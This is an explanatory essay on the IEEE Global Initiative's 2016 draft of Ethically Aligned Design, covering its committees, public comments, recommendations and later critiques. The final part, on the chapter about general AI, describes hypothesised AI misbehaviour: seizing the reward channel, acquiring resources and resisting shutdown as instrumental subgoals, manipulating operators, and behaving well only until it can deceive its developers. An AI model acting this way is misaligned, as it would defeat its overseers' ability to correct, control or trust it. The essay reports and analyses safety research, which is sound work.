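# The IEEE Global Initiative and the First Draft of Ethically Aligned Design (2016)

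## How the Initiative was set up and how it wrote the draft

The IEEE Global Initiative is a program in which engineers, lawyers, philosophers and officials write ethical guidance for the people who build artificial intelligence and autonomous systems. Autonomous systems include robots, such as driverless cars and care robots, and software, such as programs for medical diagnosis. The Initiative began in April 2016. On 13 December 2016 it released its first product, a 136-page draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, and asked for public comment. Two more versions followed, and a set of related engineering standards developed alongside them.

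### IEEE and its standards arm

IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional body that had more than 400,000 members in over 160 countries when the draft appeared. It runs conferences, publishes research and develops technical standards through the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE-SA). IEEE Standards University's *Ethically Aligned Standards* (2017) defines a technical standard as a formal document that sets uniform engineering criteria, methods, processes or practices and is developed through an accredited consensus process. IEEE-SA's most familiar standard is 802.11, better known as Wi-Fi.

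The Initiative is part of Industry Connections, an IEEE-SA program for the stage before formal standards work, and is not itself a standards committee. In the program, people from different organisations meet to work out their thinking on a fast-changing technology, which may lead to ideas for standards. IEEE described this in the launch announcement as helping to "incubate" new standards. John C. Havens, the Initiative's executive director, explained in the IEEE Standards University magazine that the Initiative can only recommend a standard, and that only IEEE-SA can create one.

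### Launch and leadership

Informal work started in late 2015, according to *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a set of slides by Newman, a senior director of IEEE-SA. The Initiative launched publicly on 5 April 2016 as "The Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in the Design of Autonomous Systems". The name did not mention artificial intelligence, although IEEE listed it, along with machine learning and deep learning, among the fields it wanted to cover. By December the name had become "The IEEE Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems". A year later it was "The IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems", and IEEE now runs it under that name with "2.0" added after "Initiative".

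Konstantinos Karachalios, the managing director of IEEE-SA, explained the reasons for the launch in IEEE Standards University's *Ethical Standards for AI/AS Development*. He is an engineer with a doctorate in nuclear reactor safety who had worked at the European Patent Office. The Initiative aimed to get past "both the fear and the uncritical admiration" that surrounded the technology, and to show that attention to ethical values would both help innovation and calm the fear. (IEEE replaced "fear" with "paranoia" in a later background sheet.) Karachalios argued that people who build first and consider the harms afterwards may lead humanity to outcomes nobody wants. He offered no evidence for the claim about innovation, which the Initiative was supposed to demonstrate.

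Three people led the work:

- Raja Chatila, the chair, was a roboticist who directed a robotics institute in Paris and had been president of IEEE's Robotics and Automation Society.
- Kay Firth-Butterfield, the vice-chair, was a British barrister and part-time judge who taught AI law and policy in Texas.
- Havens was a writer on technology and wellbeing, formerly a public relations executive and, for fifteen years, a professional actor.

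The three were part of a fifteen-member executive committee, which included people from universities, companies such as Cisco and EMC, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI.

### Writing the draft

The launch announcement scheduled the first face-to-face meeting for that August in The Hague, at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI). Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, co-chaired one of the committees. His blog post *Ethically Aligned Design* (Winfield, 2016), published two days after the draft came out, places the meeting at the end of the month. On the draft's last page, IEEE thanks 92 people who attended an event called "SEAS Europe", probably the Hague meeting, and helped revise the text.

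Most other meetings were held by telephone, on what Winfield called "a very demanding timetable". He doubted that the group would have met it without Havens's energy. The draft was published only three and a half months after the meeting in The Hague, and its copyright page still had placeholders, with "Month 20xx" for the date and a row of x's in the book number.

Each chapter had its own committee. A seven-person drafting committee under Firth-Butterfield was responsible for reworking drafts with the committee chairs after face-to-face meetings, and IEEE's general counsel, Eileen Lach, reviewed the entire document. IEEE credits the document to "over one hundred global thought leaders and experts". That is true of the document as a whole but a little misleading about individual chapters, because the membership lists give 25 names for the committee on embedding values and only six for the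 committee on general AI. Some people served on two committees. Firth-Butterfield co-chaired both the first and the last, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute chaired the weapons committee and co-chaired the one on general AI.

### The eight chapters and their common form

The chapters are listed here with the number of issues that the executive summary gives for each:

1. General Principles (4)
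2. Embedding Values into Autonomous Intelligent Systems (7)
3. Methodologies to Guide Ethical Research and Design (12)
4. Safety and Beneficence of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) (4)
5. Personal Data and Individual Access Control (8)
6. Reframing Autonomous Weapons Systems (11)
7. Economics/Humanitarian Issues (9)
8. Law (4)

AGI in the fourth title means a system that performs at or above human level in multiple areas, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field.

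All eight committees used the same format. They stated each issue as a question or a complaint ("Ethics is not part of degree programs"), explained the problem in a background passage, and gave a candidate recommendation, which they did not yet present as final. They often added a list of further reading. In the opening chapter, whose four principles concern human benefit, responsibility, transparency, and education and awareness, the first issue is how to ensure that AI does not infringe human rights. The background cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and several treaties, and adds that people must always be able to trace the root cause of any harm. The committee then recommends, among other things, governance frameworks, including standards and regulatory bodies, to oversee safety assurance and accident investigation.

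This format let people from very different professions write alongside each other and publish problems they had only begun to answer. The recommendation in the example leaves open who would set up the regulatory bodies and what powers they would have.

### What the document was not

IEEE called the draft "a working reference tool" and stated in its disclaimers that "this document is NOT AN IEEE STANDARD". It also wrote that the draft was not a position, a policy statement or a formal report, and that it was neither a code of conduct nor a professional code of ethics, since engineers already had such codes.

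IEEE retreated slightly from its earlier plan by declining to call the draft a code. In April, it had expected the committees to supply "language for codes of conduct" as well as ideas for standards. By the time of the draft, Chatila was saying, "We're not issuing a formal code of ethics", in an interview quoted in Futurism's *The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Issues Guide on AI Ethics*. He added that no hard-coded rules were really possible.

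Part of this is ordinary legal caution (the liability notice offers the work "AS IS" and "WITH ALL FAULTS"), but the note on membership goes further. Under that note, a name in a committee list showed only that the person sat on the committee, and members "may not have achieved final consensus" on the content. For example, Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, is listed as a member of the weapons committee, but that does not prove he endorsed any particular sentence of its chapter. The views were not those of the members' employers either. Although IEEE described the method as "consensus building", consensus was still an aim when the draft appeared. Nobody could comply with the document or breach it, but organisations could use whatever parts they liked, because IEEE released it under a Creative Commons licence for non-commercial use.

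### Who took part

IEEE acknowledged in the draft that, although its experts came from all but one continent, "most of us come from North America and Europe", and said it needed to widen its cultural horizons. The economics committee listed the need for more active members from developing nations as one of its nine issues.

The group was more mixed in other ways. Winfield estimated that about 40 per cent of the participants were women and noted many doctoral students and recent PhDs. He also welcomed the diplomats and the people from the United Nations, the US State Department and the World Economic Forum, because he thought the work would need influential advocates. Anyone could join, which helps to explain how fast the group grew. In 2017 Newman counted more than 200 experts in 13 committees, with members from India, China, Korea and Japan.

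### Public comments

Comments were due by 6 March 2017. IEEE promised to publish them by 10 April and to bring them to a meeting at the University of Texas at Austin on 5 and 6 June, where the committees would consider them for the next version. Winfield likened the procedure to the "requests for comments" through which engineers had defined the internet. According to IEEE, the draft drew more than 200 pages of feedback by the deadline. The campaign group Privacy International was among those who responded, with its *Submission to the IEEE Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence*.

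The most detailed set of reactions came from Japan, shortly after the deadline but in time for Austin. The Initiative wanted more Japanese participants in the second version, and Arisa Ema and Katsue Nagakura organised workshops in Nagoya, Kyoto and Tokyo in April and May 2017. They collected the comments in the IEEE Global AI Ethics Japan Committee's *IEEE Workshop in Japan 参加者からのコメント* ("comments from participants", 2017). The 44 participants included 23 academics, split almost evenly between computing and the humanities and social sciences; the others came from government, industry, the media and elsewhere. The organisers listed each comment separately with its speaker's field and did not try to reconcile them, so the list shows the range of opinion but not how many people held each view.

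Several participants doubted that engineers had any reason to join in. One computing researcher thought that standards should come after the technology, and that engineers distrusted a process that began with political agreement. A public-sector participant said companies kept their distance because accepting the draft's heavy stress on accountability would put a noose around their own necks. Others at the same meetings said companies could benefit, because a recognised standard would give them a seal of approval and a strict one would favour whichever firm had the technology to meet it.

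An industry participant saw no logic in the order of the document's chapters, and someone from the media asked for a list of the topics that the committees had discussed and dropped. Some were unsure who the guidance was for, because "developer" could mean the person who writes the algorithm or the person who trains it on data. One participant objected that the whole text assumed good faith and could not stop anyone who meant harm.

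Participants disagreed about the chapter on AGI. Some thought that merely including the term made the document about the future and less useful in practice. A participant from industry thought it useful for that very reason, because a clear line between AGI and ordinary machine learning would free companies to adopt machine learning immediately. A computing researcher found the chapter too short-sighted and wanted more about real AGI. A humanities scholar said that the word "Reframing" in the title of the weapons chapter suggested that the committee had accepted autonomous weapons, and another participant asked why the title did not simply say "ban".

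Comments at these workshops also gave some support to the concern about a mostly Western membership. One scholar said that IEEE's teaching on engineering ethics reaches Japanese textbooks, and that its encouragement of American-style whistle-blowing would not work in Japan. A computing researcher asked whether a standard, which by nature reduces variety, could respect cultural diversity at all. A public-sector participant wanted IEEE to say, at least in outline, which of the Japanese comments it had adopted.

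On 12 January 2017, the research team of a company called Artificial General Intelligence Inc. published a much more hostile response on a blogging site. The team argued that nobody had shown AGI to be near, and that IEEE had failed to separate pure research from product engineering, so rules meant for driverless cars might slow science. They also wrote that an AGI bound to serve humanity would be a slave with good reason to revolt. They accused IEEE of producing "nothing more than hype and fear", although the project had been founded to reduce fear. The complaint about burdens on research was premature, since the draft imposed no requirements on anyone. It would have been stronger against a regulator or standards group that turned the recommendations into rules, as the Initiative hoped would happen.

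### The later versions

IEEE released the second version in December 2017, as its *EADv2 Feedback* confirms, with five new sections and more than 250 contributors. The First Edition, which is actually the third version, came out in spring 2019, but the sources give different dates. In a notice of 25 March, *IEEE Ethically Aligned Design published* (2019), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge wrote that IEEE had launched it "today". The IEEE Standards Association's slides from the following day, *IEEE Initiatives in Autonomous & Intelligent Systems* (2019), list the launch as upcoming on 10 April. *IEEE Releases Ethics Guide in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems Design* (2019), from the American engineers' society NSPE, also gives April. Perhaps IEEE published the text in late March and held the formal launch in April.

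## What the draft advised for the AI systems of its day

Seven of the draft's eight chapters deal mostly with technology that existed in 2016 or seemed close, such as driverless cars, care robots, diagnostic software and automated weapons. The advice ranges from broad principles to where safety hardware should go inside a weapon.

### The four general principles

The opening chapter, *General Principles*, applies to every kind of system, whether robot or software. Its principle of human benefit centres on human rights, but the committee also wanted AI to remain verifiably safe for as long as it operates. Besides the oversight bodies already described, the chapter calls for a method of turning legal obligations into technical requirements, though it does not supply one.

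The principle of responsibility concerns who answers for what a system does. The committee wanted courts and legislatures to clarify liability while systems were still in development, so that manufacturers and users would know their legal rights and duties. It also proposed that producers and users create registers of autonomous systems. An entry would record the system's intended use, training data, sensors, algorithms and user interface, along with its "loss function" or "reward function", the formula that scores its performance during training. An investigator could use this formula to see what the makers had set the system to pursue, for instance whether a video service trained its software to satisfy viewers or only to keep them watching. The committee did not specify who would keep the registers or who could read them.

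The committee defined transparency as the ability to discover how and why a system made a particular decision. Because a user, a certifier and a court need different explanations, it recommended new standards with measurable, testable levels of transparency. For example, a care robot would have a "why-did-you-do-that button" that makes it explain its last action, and accident investigators would have a secure store of sensor and internal data, like an aircraft's flight recorder.

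Under the education and awareness principle, which gives designers almost nothing to do, the committee wanted the public to learn about misuse of AI, including hacking and the exploitation of vulnerable users, without stirring up general fear of the technology. It suggested using social media and having police officers run workshops modelled on their school safety talks.

### Why the committee chose norms over values

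The committee on embedding values considered the concept of a value so complex that it was hard to imagine a part of a program that corresponds to one. A norm is more manageable, because it is an instruction to act in a defined way in a defined context. For example, privacy is a value, while "knock before entering a patient's room" is a norm, and a robot can obey it without any internal representation of privacy. The committee argued that a community's whole network of norms probably reflects its values, so a machine that followed the network would reflect them too.

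A weakness of that argument is that communities have bad norms as well as good ones, and a system that copied them faithfully would copy both. As a safeguard, the committee advised designers to involve, at every stage from design to marketing, members of groups that a system might disadvantage.

It divided the work into three tasks, which designers would repeat as they learned more:

1. Identify the norms of the community that the system will affect.
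2. Implement those norms in the system.
3. Evaluate whether the system's norms fit those of the people around it.

Social and moral norms are harder to identify than laws, because people express them through behaviour, language and custom. They also vary between communities, even ones as small as a family, and a driverless car needs different norms from a hospital robot. The committee therefore dismissed a universal set of norms as unrealistic. It wanted researchers from several disciplines to document the norms of particular communities and make them available to designers.

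The norms that researchers find will often conflict, which the committee called "moral overload". It advised following the priorities that the larger groups of stakeholders share, even against the wishes of the designer, manufacturer or client, and stating the reasons explicitly so that an outsider can examine them. Since priorities change, the system might also question its users or learn from their responses. The preference for larger groups can conflict with the committee's request for special attention to vulnerable and under-represented people. In such cases, the committee asked only that designers be aware of the conflict and open about how they handle it.

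The committee had the least to offer on implementation. It described top-down methods, in which a system checks possible actions against rules or principles, and bottom-up methods, in which a system learns human values from experience, somewhat as a child does. Its recommendation began, "Research on this front should be encouraged." Later in the chapter, the committee mentioned one working technique, the "consequence engine" of Winfield and two colleagues, in which a simulator predicts the results of each action a robot could take next and the robot uses the predictions to choose. An inspector can follow that reasoning far more easily than the workings of a system that has learned from data.

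The committee preferred to evaluate whether a machine's norms were compatible with human norms, rather than identical to them. For example, people might expect a machine, but not another person, to destroy itself to prevent harm to a human. Testing would begin before release, in places such as Japan's special zones for trying out robots, and continue throughout the system's life. Evaluators would measure approval and trust, although trust can be too high because people tend to rely on technology beyond its abilities. The committee thought a written disclaimer was not enough protection and wanted each system to tell users when its confidence in a solution changed. It also asked regulators to set a minimum level of "value alignment" (here, the fit between machine and human norms) that a third party could check before deployment.

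### A care robot and an alcoholic's drink

The committee's reading list on moral overload includes a poll about care robots, but the committee did not analyze the case. The application of the three tasks here is therefore an illustration, and only the recommendations credited to the committee come from the draft.

The poll appears in the Open Roboethics Institute's *Should a carebot bring an alcoholic a drink?*, and Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) carries the same report. Emma is 68, an alcoholic, and too frail to fetch things. Her doctor has advised her to stop drinking, but she tells her care robot to bring her a drink. Should the robot obey, and does the answer depend on who owns it? In a parallel case, Jack, a severely obese man of 42 who has had a stroke, asks for junk food.

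The pollsters received 325 responses. In both cases, more than three-quarters of respondents thought the robot should obey at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half thought so if someone else did. Almost half of those who answered "always" for a patient-owned robot switched to "never" when someone else owned it. Yet when the pollsters asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents split evenly.

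A designer who begins with identification would find at least two conflicting norms in Emma's home, doing what the patient asks and following the doctor's orders. This is moral overload. If the designer follows the committee's advice and adopts the priorities of the larger group, the poll suggests a conditional norm, under which the robot sometimes fetches the drink if Emma owns the robot and refuses if the hospital does. This norm has the right form because it gives an instruction for a defined context. But the committee also required an explicit rationale, and the respondents could not agree that ownership was a good reason for the difference. Emma is old and ill, which makes her one of the vulnerable people whose interests a majority might overlook. The pollsters also did not describe their respondents, who may have had little in common with the patients, families and nurses who would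 live with such a robot.

A programmer could implement the norm from the top down by writing it as a rule. One respondent proposed a version in which the robot refuses once or twice, with some caring words, and then obeys. Another wanted the patient and the doctor to go through the programming together, so that part of the decision would be made in Emma's home. A bottom-up robot might instead learn from how human nurses handle such requests. A consequence engine could predict the results of fetching the drink and of refusing to, but somebody would still have to decide how much Emma's health counts against her independence.

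The designer would then evaluate the robot with real patients in a test home, checking whether they understand its refusals and still trust it with their medicines afterwards. People might resent a refusal from a machine that they would accept from a nurse, and the committee had this kind of difference in mind when it preferred compatible norms. The explanation button would help here, and a log of the robot's behaviour would help if Emma came to harm. Evaluators would also have to return later, because her condition and wishes may change.

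### Weapons and personal data

The weapons chapter is more forceful. Its central demand is "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, which requires a commander who is present and aware of events on the ground as they happen. The chapter comes close to calling for a ban, since the committee wrote that weapons operating without such control should be prohibited and that building autonomous weapons for use against people is unethical.

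The committee also found it difficult to define control. If a weapon requests permission to fire and the operator grants it, it is unclear how long that permission should last. A delay of less than a second before firing would probably be acceptable, but several minutes might not be, because the situation could have changed. Defences such as Iron Dome already detect and intercept incoming missiles within seconds, which leaves the operator little to decide except when to switch them off. The committee referred the question of authorisation to a future workshop that would include militaries and humanitarian organisations.

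Its other proposals are more specific:

- Every weapon should keep audit trails and logs that identify its authorised users.
- The hardware that requires human approval should be part of the operating hardware, so that nobody can easily remove it and make the weapon fully autonomous.
- Markings on the outside, on the inside and in the software should make each weapon attributable to whoever deployed it.
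- Professional codes, which usually govern how members behave, should also cover what members build.

The data committee proposed an "algorithmic guardian", a personal AI that would track what its user had agreed to share, negotiate terms with companies and withdraw consent if they broke those terms. IEEE noted that some firms already sold partial versions.

### Whether such advice changes practice

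An engineer could agree with most of these recommendations and carry on as before. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, developed this objection by comparing AI with medicine. He counted at least 84 initiatives that had published principles for AI. Many of these principles resemble the classic principles of medical ethics, but he gave four reasons why they may work less well in AI. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have duties to put the patient first, whereas a company's developers answer to its shareholders. Medicine has a long professional history from which to judge what a good doctor does. It also has tested ways of turning principles into daily practice, including ethics committees and the study of past cases. Finally, a negligent doctor can lose their licence to practise, while IEEE can at most expel a member.

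Mittelstadt also argued that words such as "fairness" and "dignity" conceal disagreement, because people with different politics can endorse the same word and want different things from it. This criticism applies well to the draft's four principles, but less well to the values chapter, whose committee said openly that values differ and conflict. But the committee then made the designer responsible for resolving those conflicts, which Mittelstadt thought everyone was postponing.

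Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 sets of guidelines and asked whether they affect decisions in AI development. His short answer was "No, most often not." Two of the 21 were versions of *Ethically Aligned Design*, one for public discussion, which he dated to 2016, and the 2019 edition. He found no notes on technical implementation in either. Mittelstadt considered the IEEE work an exception to the general lack of technical definitions and explanations, but added that its uptake in business "remains to be seen". Both judgements are defensible, because the draft contains many technical suggestions, such as logs and interlocks, but no instructions for building them. However, Hagendorff did not always read carefully. He reported that none of the guidelines discussed existential threats from AI, although the 2016 draft has a chapter on general AI and superintelligence.

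Hagendorff's main experimental evidence came from *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018). The study tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, rather than the IEEE draft. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers how they would respond to 11 short scenarios. They told some participants to consider the code and compared their answers with those of participants who had not seen it. They found no statistically significant difference on any scenario for either students or professionals.

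The experiment measured what people said they would do after one reading, and failing to detect an effect does not prove there is none, so Hagendorff's conclusion that the effectiveness of such codes is "almost zero" goes too far. Murphy-Hill was more cautious in a statement from NC State (2018), saying that the team had been "unable to find any effect". According to the research blog Never Work in Theory (2022), participants who knew a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would do the same, although that sample was very small. If the result holds, concrete cases may influence engineers more than principles do, which would be a reason to use examples like Emma's.

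For *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues interviewed six people at five companies that develop AI. The firms ranged from fewer than 25 employees to more than 100,000 and worked in fields including healthcare, consulting and vehicles. All six interviewees said that ethics was useful to their organisation but that their development practices did not take it into account. One chief technology officer avoided the word "ethics" because everyone understands it differently. In 2016, the IEEE committee on design methods had warned that organisations may avoid the word and then struggle to apply ethical standards.

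The interviewees did more than their flat "no" suggests. Developers at four of the five companies wanted to keep track of who decided what during a project, and had acted on this, mostly through documentation. All six had some idea of how they would respond if a system misbehaved, though two had little more in mind than being willing to react and apologise. They thought of harm mainly as physical harm and left the final responsibility to the user. Vakkuri and colleagues blamed the gap on a lack of tools and said the IEEE guidelines were not "actionable". They also concluded that regulation makes developers more aware of ethics, but the medical developer they quoted on this point said strict rules made the team think about ethics even less.

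Six interviews are too few to represent an industry. The study also refers to the 2019 edition, which had been out for only a few months, so it describes conditions around the time the guidance came out and cannot measure its effect.

More recent research supports Mittelstadt's point about commercial pressure. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of software developers, 14 of the 22 respondents who put release deadlines first said that this interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of the 25 who put investors' expectations first. Those who put quality standards first reported significantly less interference. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), based on a survey and interviews with practitioners, reports "disconnects" between practice and guidance on involving the people a system affects. The IEEE committee had urged such involvement throughout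 the engineering process. The draft also called for ethics to be a core subject for engineers from university onwards, but *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) cites a 2023 survey across 20 countries in which few practitioners had any formal education in ethics.

Guidelines can be specific enough for researchers to measure their uptake. For *What Should I Do?* (2026), researchers drew up guidelines for software developers who use AI tools, and a year later surveyed a new group at Microsoft and Pfizer. They set the threshold for consensus at 70 per cent adoption and marked each guideline that fell below it. The guidelines covered how developers work with AI, a narrower subject than the ethics of what they build. But a similar survey of the 2016 draft would be difficult, because developers could hardly say whether they had adopted a recommendation to encourage research.

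Vague principles may still be useful inside a company. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) accepts that they are vague and proposes them as a "North Star" for internal audits until formal standards exist. This would at least make auditors responsible for checking a system against the company's declared principles before release.

The Initiative's reply was that the draft was raw material for standards. IEEE expected to submit parts of it to the formal standards process, and three standards projects already had approval when the draft came out. The committee on general principles wrote that its principles would eventually "underpin and scaffold" norms and standards. On this view, a demand for transparency succeeds if it leads a working group to define levels of transparency that someone can test. But IEEE had also hoped that the draft itself would become a key reference for technologists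 in their work, and the objection still applies to that use. Standards could provide the methods that Mittelstadt found missing, but they would not by themselves provide the sanctions, because companies are generally free to ignore an IEEE standard unless a law or a contract requires it.

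## The chapter on general AI and superintelligence

The fourth chapter of the 2016 draft is seven pages long and deals with systems that did not yet exist. Its committee thought future AI could change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The change might bring great prosperity, but the committee saw no guarantee of a good outcome without a concerted effort by AI researchers. It therefore addressed most of its advice to research teams and the organisations that employ them.

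### The committee and its sources

IEEE listed six members in December 2016:

- Malo Bourgon (co-chair) was chief operating officer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to keep very capable AI under control.
- Richard Mallah (co-chair) directed AI projects at the Future of Life Institute and worked for the software firm Cambridge Semantics.
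- Paul Christiano was a doctoral student in theoretical computer science at Berkeley.
- Bart Selman was a professor of computer science at Cornell.
- Carrick Flynn was a research assistant at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.
- Roman Yampolskiy ran a cyber security laboratory at the University of Louisville.

Safety researchers also sat on other committees. Huw Price, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Shahar Avin, all from Cambridge, helped with the general principles. Bourgon and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, were on the values committee. Mallah and Russell were on the weapons committee, and Miles Brundage of Oxford was on the law committee.

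The chapter is largely a guide to existing research, much of it very new, with eight of the cited works dating from 2016. The most prominent of these, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei, Olah, Christiano and colleagues, describes how ordinary machine learning systems could cause accidents. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models a machine that has to learn from a person what that person wants. Others from that year are MIRI's *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* and Armstrong and Orseau's *Safely Interruptible Agents*.

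The committee relied heavily on work from its own circle. Christiano and Yampolskiy each wrote or co-wrote three of the works on the list, several more came from MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and none is by a critic of the idea that AGI would be dangerous. But the committee gave no date for AGI and did not argue that it was near. Artificial General Intelligence Inc. complained that nobody had shown AGI to be close, but this does not refute the committee's case, which is conditional on systems becoming much more capable.

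### How a badly specified objective does harm

A learning system's objective function, the formula that scores it, only approximates what the designers want. If they leave something out, the system may score well by doing something they never intended. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of an imaginary cleaning robot that earns a reward whenever it sees no mess. The robot can collect the reward by switching off its camera.

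The IEEE committee took several types of failure from the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". A system may have an incentive to seize control of the channel that delivers its reward, because it could then give itself a high score without doing the work. It may also fail under "distributional shift", when conditions in use differ from those in training. For example, a robot that learned to clean offices might use methods that are dangerous in a factory. A system that learns by trial and error may also do damage during a trial, for example by pushing a wet mop into an electrical socket.

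The committee then gave a more general argument, from Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012. Whatever a system's objective is, the system will usually achieve more of it with more money, computing power or other resources, and none of it after somebody switches the system off. A sufficiently capable system is therefore likely to acquire resources and protect itself as steps towards almost any goal, even if it has no fear of death or desire for power. The committee called these steps "convergent instrumental subgoals" and expected them unless the objective function explicitly discouraged them.

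This argument assumes a system that plans ahead and chooses actions for their effect on its objective. A program that only classifies X-rays has no use for extra resources, however accurate it becomes. The committee partly built this assumption into its definition of capability, which it measured by how well a system optimises complex objectives, how autonomously it does so, and in how many domains. The argument is plausible for systems that plan ahead, but in 2016 it rested on reasoning about ideal agents, and the committee offered no experimental evidence that real systems behaved this way.

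### The five research goals

The committee wanted teams to put significantly more effort into safety as their systems became more capable. It also recommended a "safety mindset", adapted from the security expert Bruce Schneier, which means habitually looking for ways in which a system could fail. It set five goals for all AI research teams:

1. Contribute to research on concrete safety problems.
2. Make systems transparent enough for operators to understand their reasoning.
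3. Build secure environments for developing and testing potentially unsafe systems.
4. Make systems fail gracefully when they meet hostile inputs, unfamiliar data or a sudden gain in their own capability.
5. Make systems corrigible, so that operators can shut them down or modify them.

The committee took the idea of corrigibility from a 2015 paper by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues. It asked for systems that assist with a shutdown or at least do not resist it. Assistance could matter if, for instance, a system had spread its work across thousands of machines. Rewarding a system for being switched off might stop it from resisting, but it might also lead the system to provoke its operators into switching it off. Armstrong and Orseau examined a related problem, in which a system learns to avoid interruptions because they keep reducing its reward. They showed that some standard learning methods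 do not have this bias and that a small change removes it from others.

Stopping a machine can also be dangerous. Emil Vlad, a professional engineer, made this point about a different chapter in the comments IEEE published on the 2017 version. His example was an aircraft's flight management system, which can cause an accident if it stops, so it needs a backup mode in which it keeps working. A corrigible system in charge of something similar would need a safe way to hand over control, which the AGI committee did not discuss.

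Vlad also doubted that people could understand the most advanced systems. He argued that people use AI for problems too complex for humans, so the solutions may be equally incomprehensible. That is a serious difficulty for the goal of transparency, although the committee wanted only enough theory to be confident that a system would avoid the known types of failure, even after moving from a small test environment to the wider world.

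Yampolskiy later argued in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the control problem has no solution and that AI can become safer but never completely safe. No field of engineering achieves complete safety, so the significance of his conclusion depends largely on whether a small remaining risk is acceptable. He thought that even a small risk was unacceptable when human survival was at stake. The 2016 committee set no threshold for acceptable risk.

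### Whether safety can wait

The committee also warned that it may be difficult to add safety to a system that is already capable. It compared AI development with natural selection, which produced brains by keeping whatever worked. Brains are hard to understand, and nobody knows how to change one so that its owner could be trusted with unchecked power. AI produced by brute-force search might be just as hard to align. At the other extreme, the committee imagined a perfectly rational and understandable system, and it expected real systems to fall between the two.

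The chapter's main example of an early choice with harmful consequences was how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text. C puts a special "null" character there, which takes less memory than storing the length before the text. Because C does not record the length, a careless program may copy a long text into a space that is too small and overwrite whatever is stored next to it. Attackers exploit this error, called a "buffer overflow", to take over computers. The committee thought C's developers could perhaps have avoided the problem if they had considered security as well as memory and elegance.

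The example shows how an early decision can become almost impossible to reverse once other people have built on it. It is less convincing as a guide to action. Storing the length would not have been enough, because a program must also check that length against the available space. C's developers could hardly have known which of their many decisions attackers would exploit decades later, and an AI team has the same problem. Programmers have since reduced the damage with safer languages and operating system protections, so late repairs can help even if they are expensive and incomplete.

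Developers of large language models now do much of their safety work after the main training, partly by training the model further on people's judgements of its answers, a method Christiano helped to develop. This method shows that developers can change a system's behaviour late in development, but not that the change would last in a system capable of deceiving them. The committee claimed only that retrofitting "may be difficult", which still looks right.

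The committee's practical advice was to make systems "safe by design", meaning that they should not need monitors, tripwires or limits on their actions if everything goes to plan. For example, a system with strong incentives to manipulate its operators is not safe by design, even if restrictions prevent it from doing so. The committee still wanted the restrictions as a backup in case the design failed.

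In another comment, apparently about this recommendation, Vlad said that it was good in theory but that managers often skip such work because of schedules and cost. He blamed pressure from customers and competitors. He suggested legal and economic measures to make companies bear the cost of accidents, while the committee had proposed nothing comparable.

### Review boards, operators and openness

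The committee recommended review boards for projects that aim at very capable AI, for three reasons. Researchers would find it hard to predict unintended harms. They would face new moral questions, including whether some AI systems or simulations matter morally in themselves. They were also subject to biases that could make them too optimistic about their own work. The committee wrote that Google DeepMind and Lucid AI already had such boards, citing a 2015 article by Havens, the Initiative's executive director.

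The boards would consist of impartial experts from different fields and would follow each project from the beginning. Teams would decide in advance which events required a special review, such as a system far exceeding expectations, improving itself rapidly or resisting correction. Deciding early helps because a team that has just had a spectacular result will find it hard to judge whether the result is alarming.

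However, the committee did not specify who would appoint the experts or whether they could stop a project. Ross Nippoldt, a software test engineer at Thomson Reuters, raised the problem more broadly in his comments on the 2017 version. He listed industries in which self-regulation had failed, from banking to tobacco, and asked IEEE to recommend unbiased checks by third parties, which a board appointed by the company itself would not provide.

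The committee also worried about how much would depend on the character of the one team that deployed a highly capable system. It therefore recommended designs that would lead to good outcomes "regardless of the moral fortitude of the research team". It did not mention that this goal conflicts with corrigibility. If operators can modify a system however they like, a malicious operator can use it to do harm, but if the system refuses harmful modifications, it is no longer fully corrigible. Developers could reduce the conflict by requiring several independent people to approve each change.

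The committee wanted researchers to share safety work freely across companies and countries, although commercial development gave them reasons to keep it secret. For other research, it followed a 2016 paper by Bostrom and advised weighing the benefits of publishing against the risks. The distinction between safety work and other research is sensible but hard to apply, since a technique that makes a system follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

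The committee thought staff who believed their laboratory was ignoring the best safety practices should be able to tell the wider AI research community "without fear of retribution". Such a warning might reveal the kind of technical result that the committee thought a laboratory could have good reason to withhold. The committee left institutions to work out how to protect staff.

### Two meanings of "aligned"

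The word "aligned" in the draft's title covers two ideas. The values committee considered a system aligned if its norms fitted those of the community in which it worked. The AGI committee wrote about aligning systems "with the interests of the operators", and was mainly concerned with whether a system would pursue the objective its makers intended.

A system can be aligned in one sense and not in the other. A care robot might follow all of a household's norms during testing but have a faulty objective that causes harm in a new situation. Conversely, an advertising system might do exactly what its operators want while violating the norms of the people it targets. The evaluation methods also differ. Measuring users' approval and trust, as the values committee suggested, would not reveal a system that behaves well only because it has not yet had the opportunity to misbehave.

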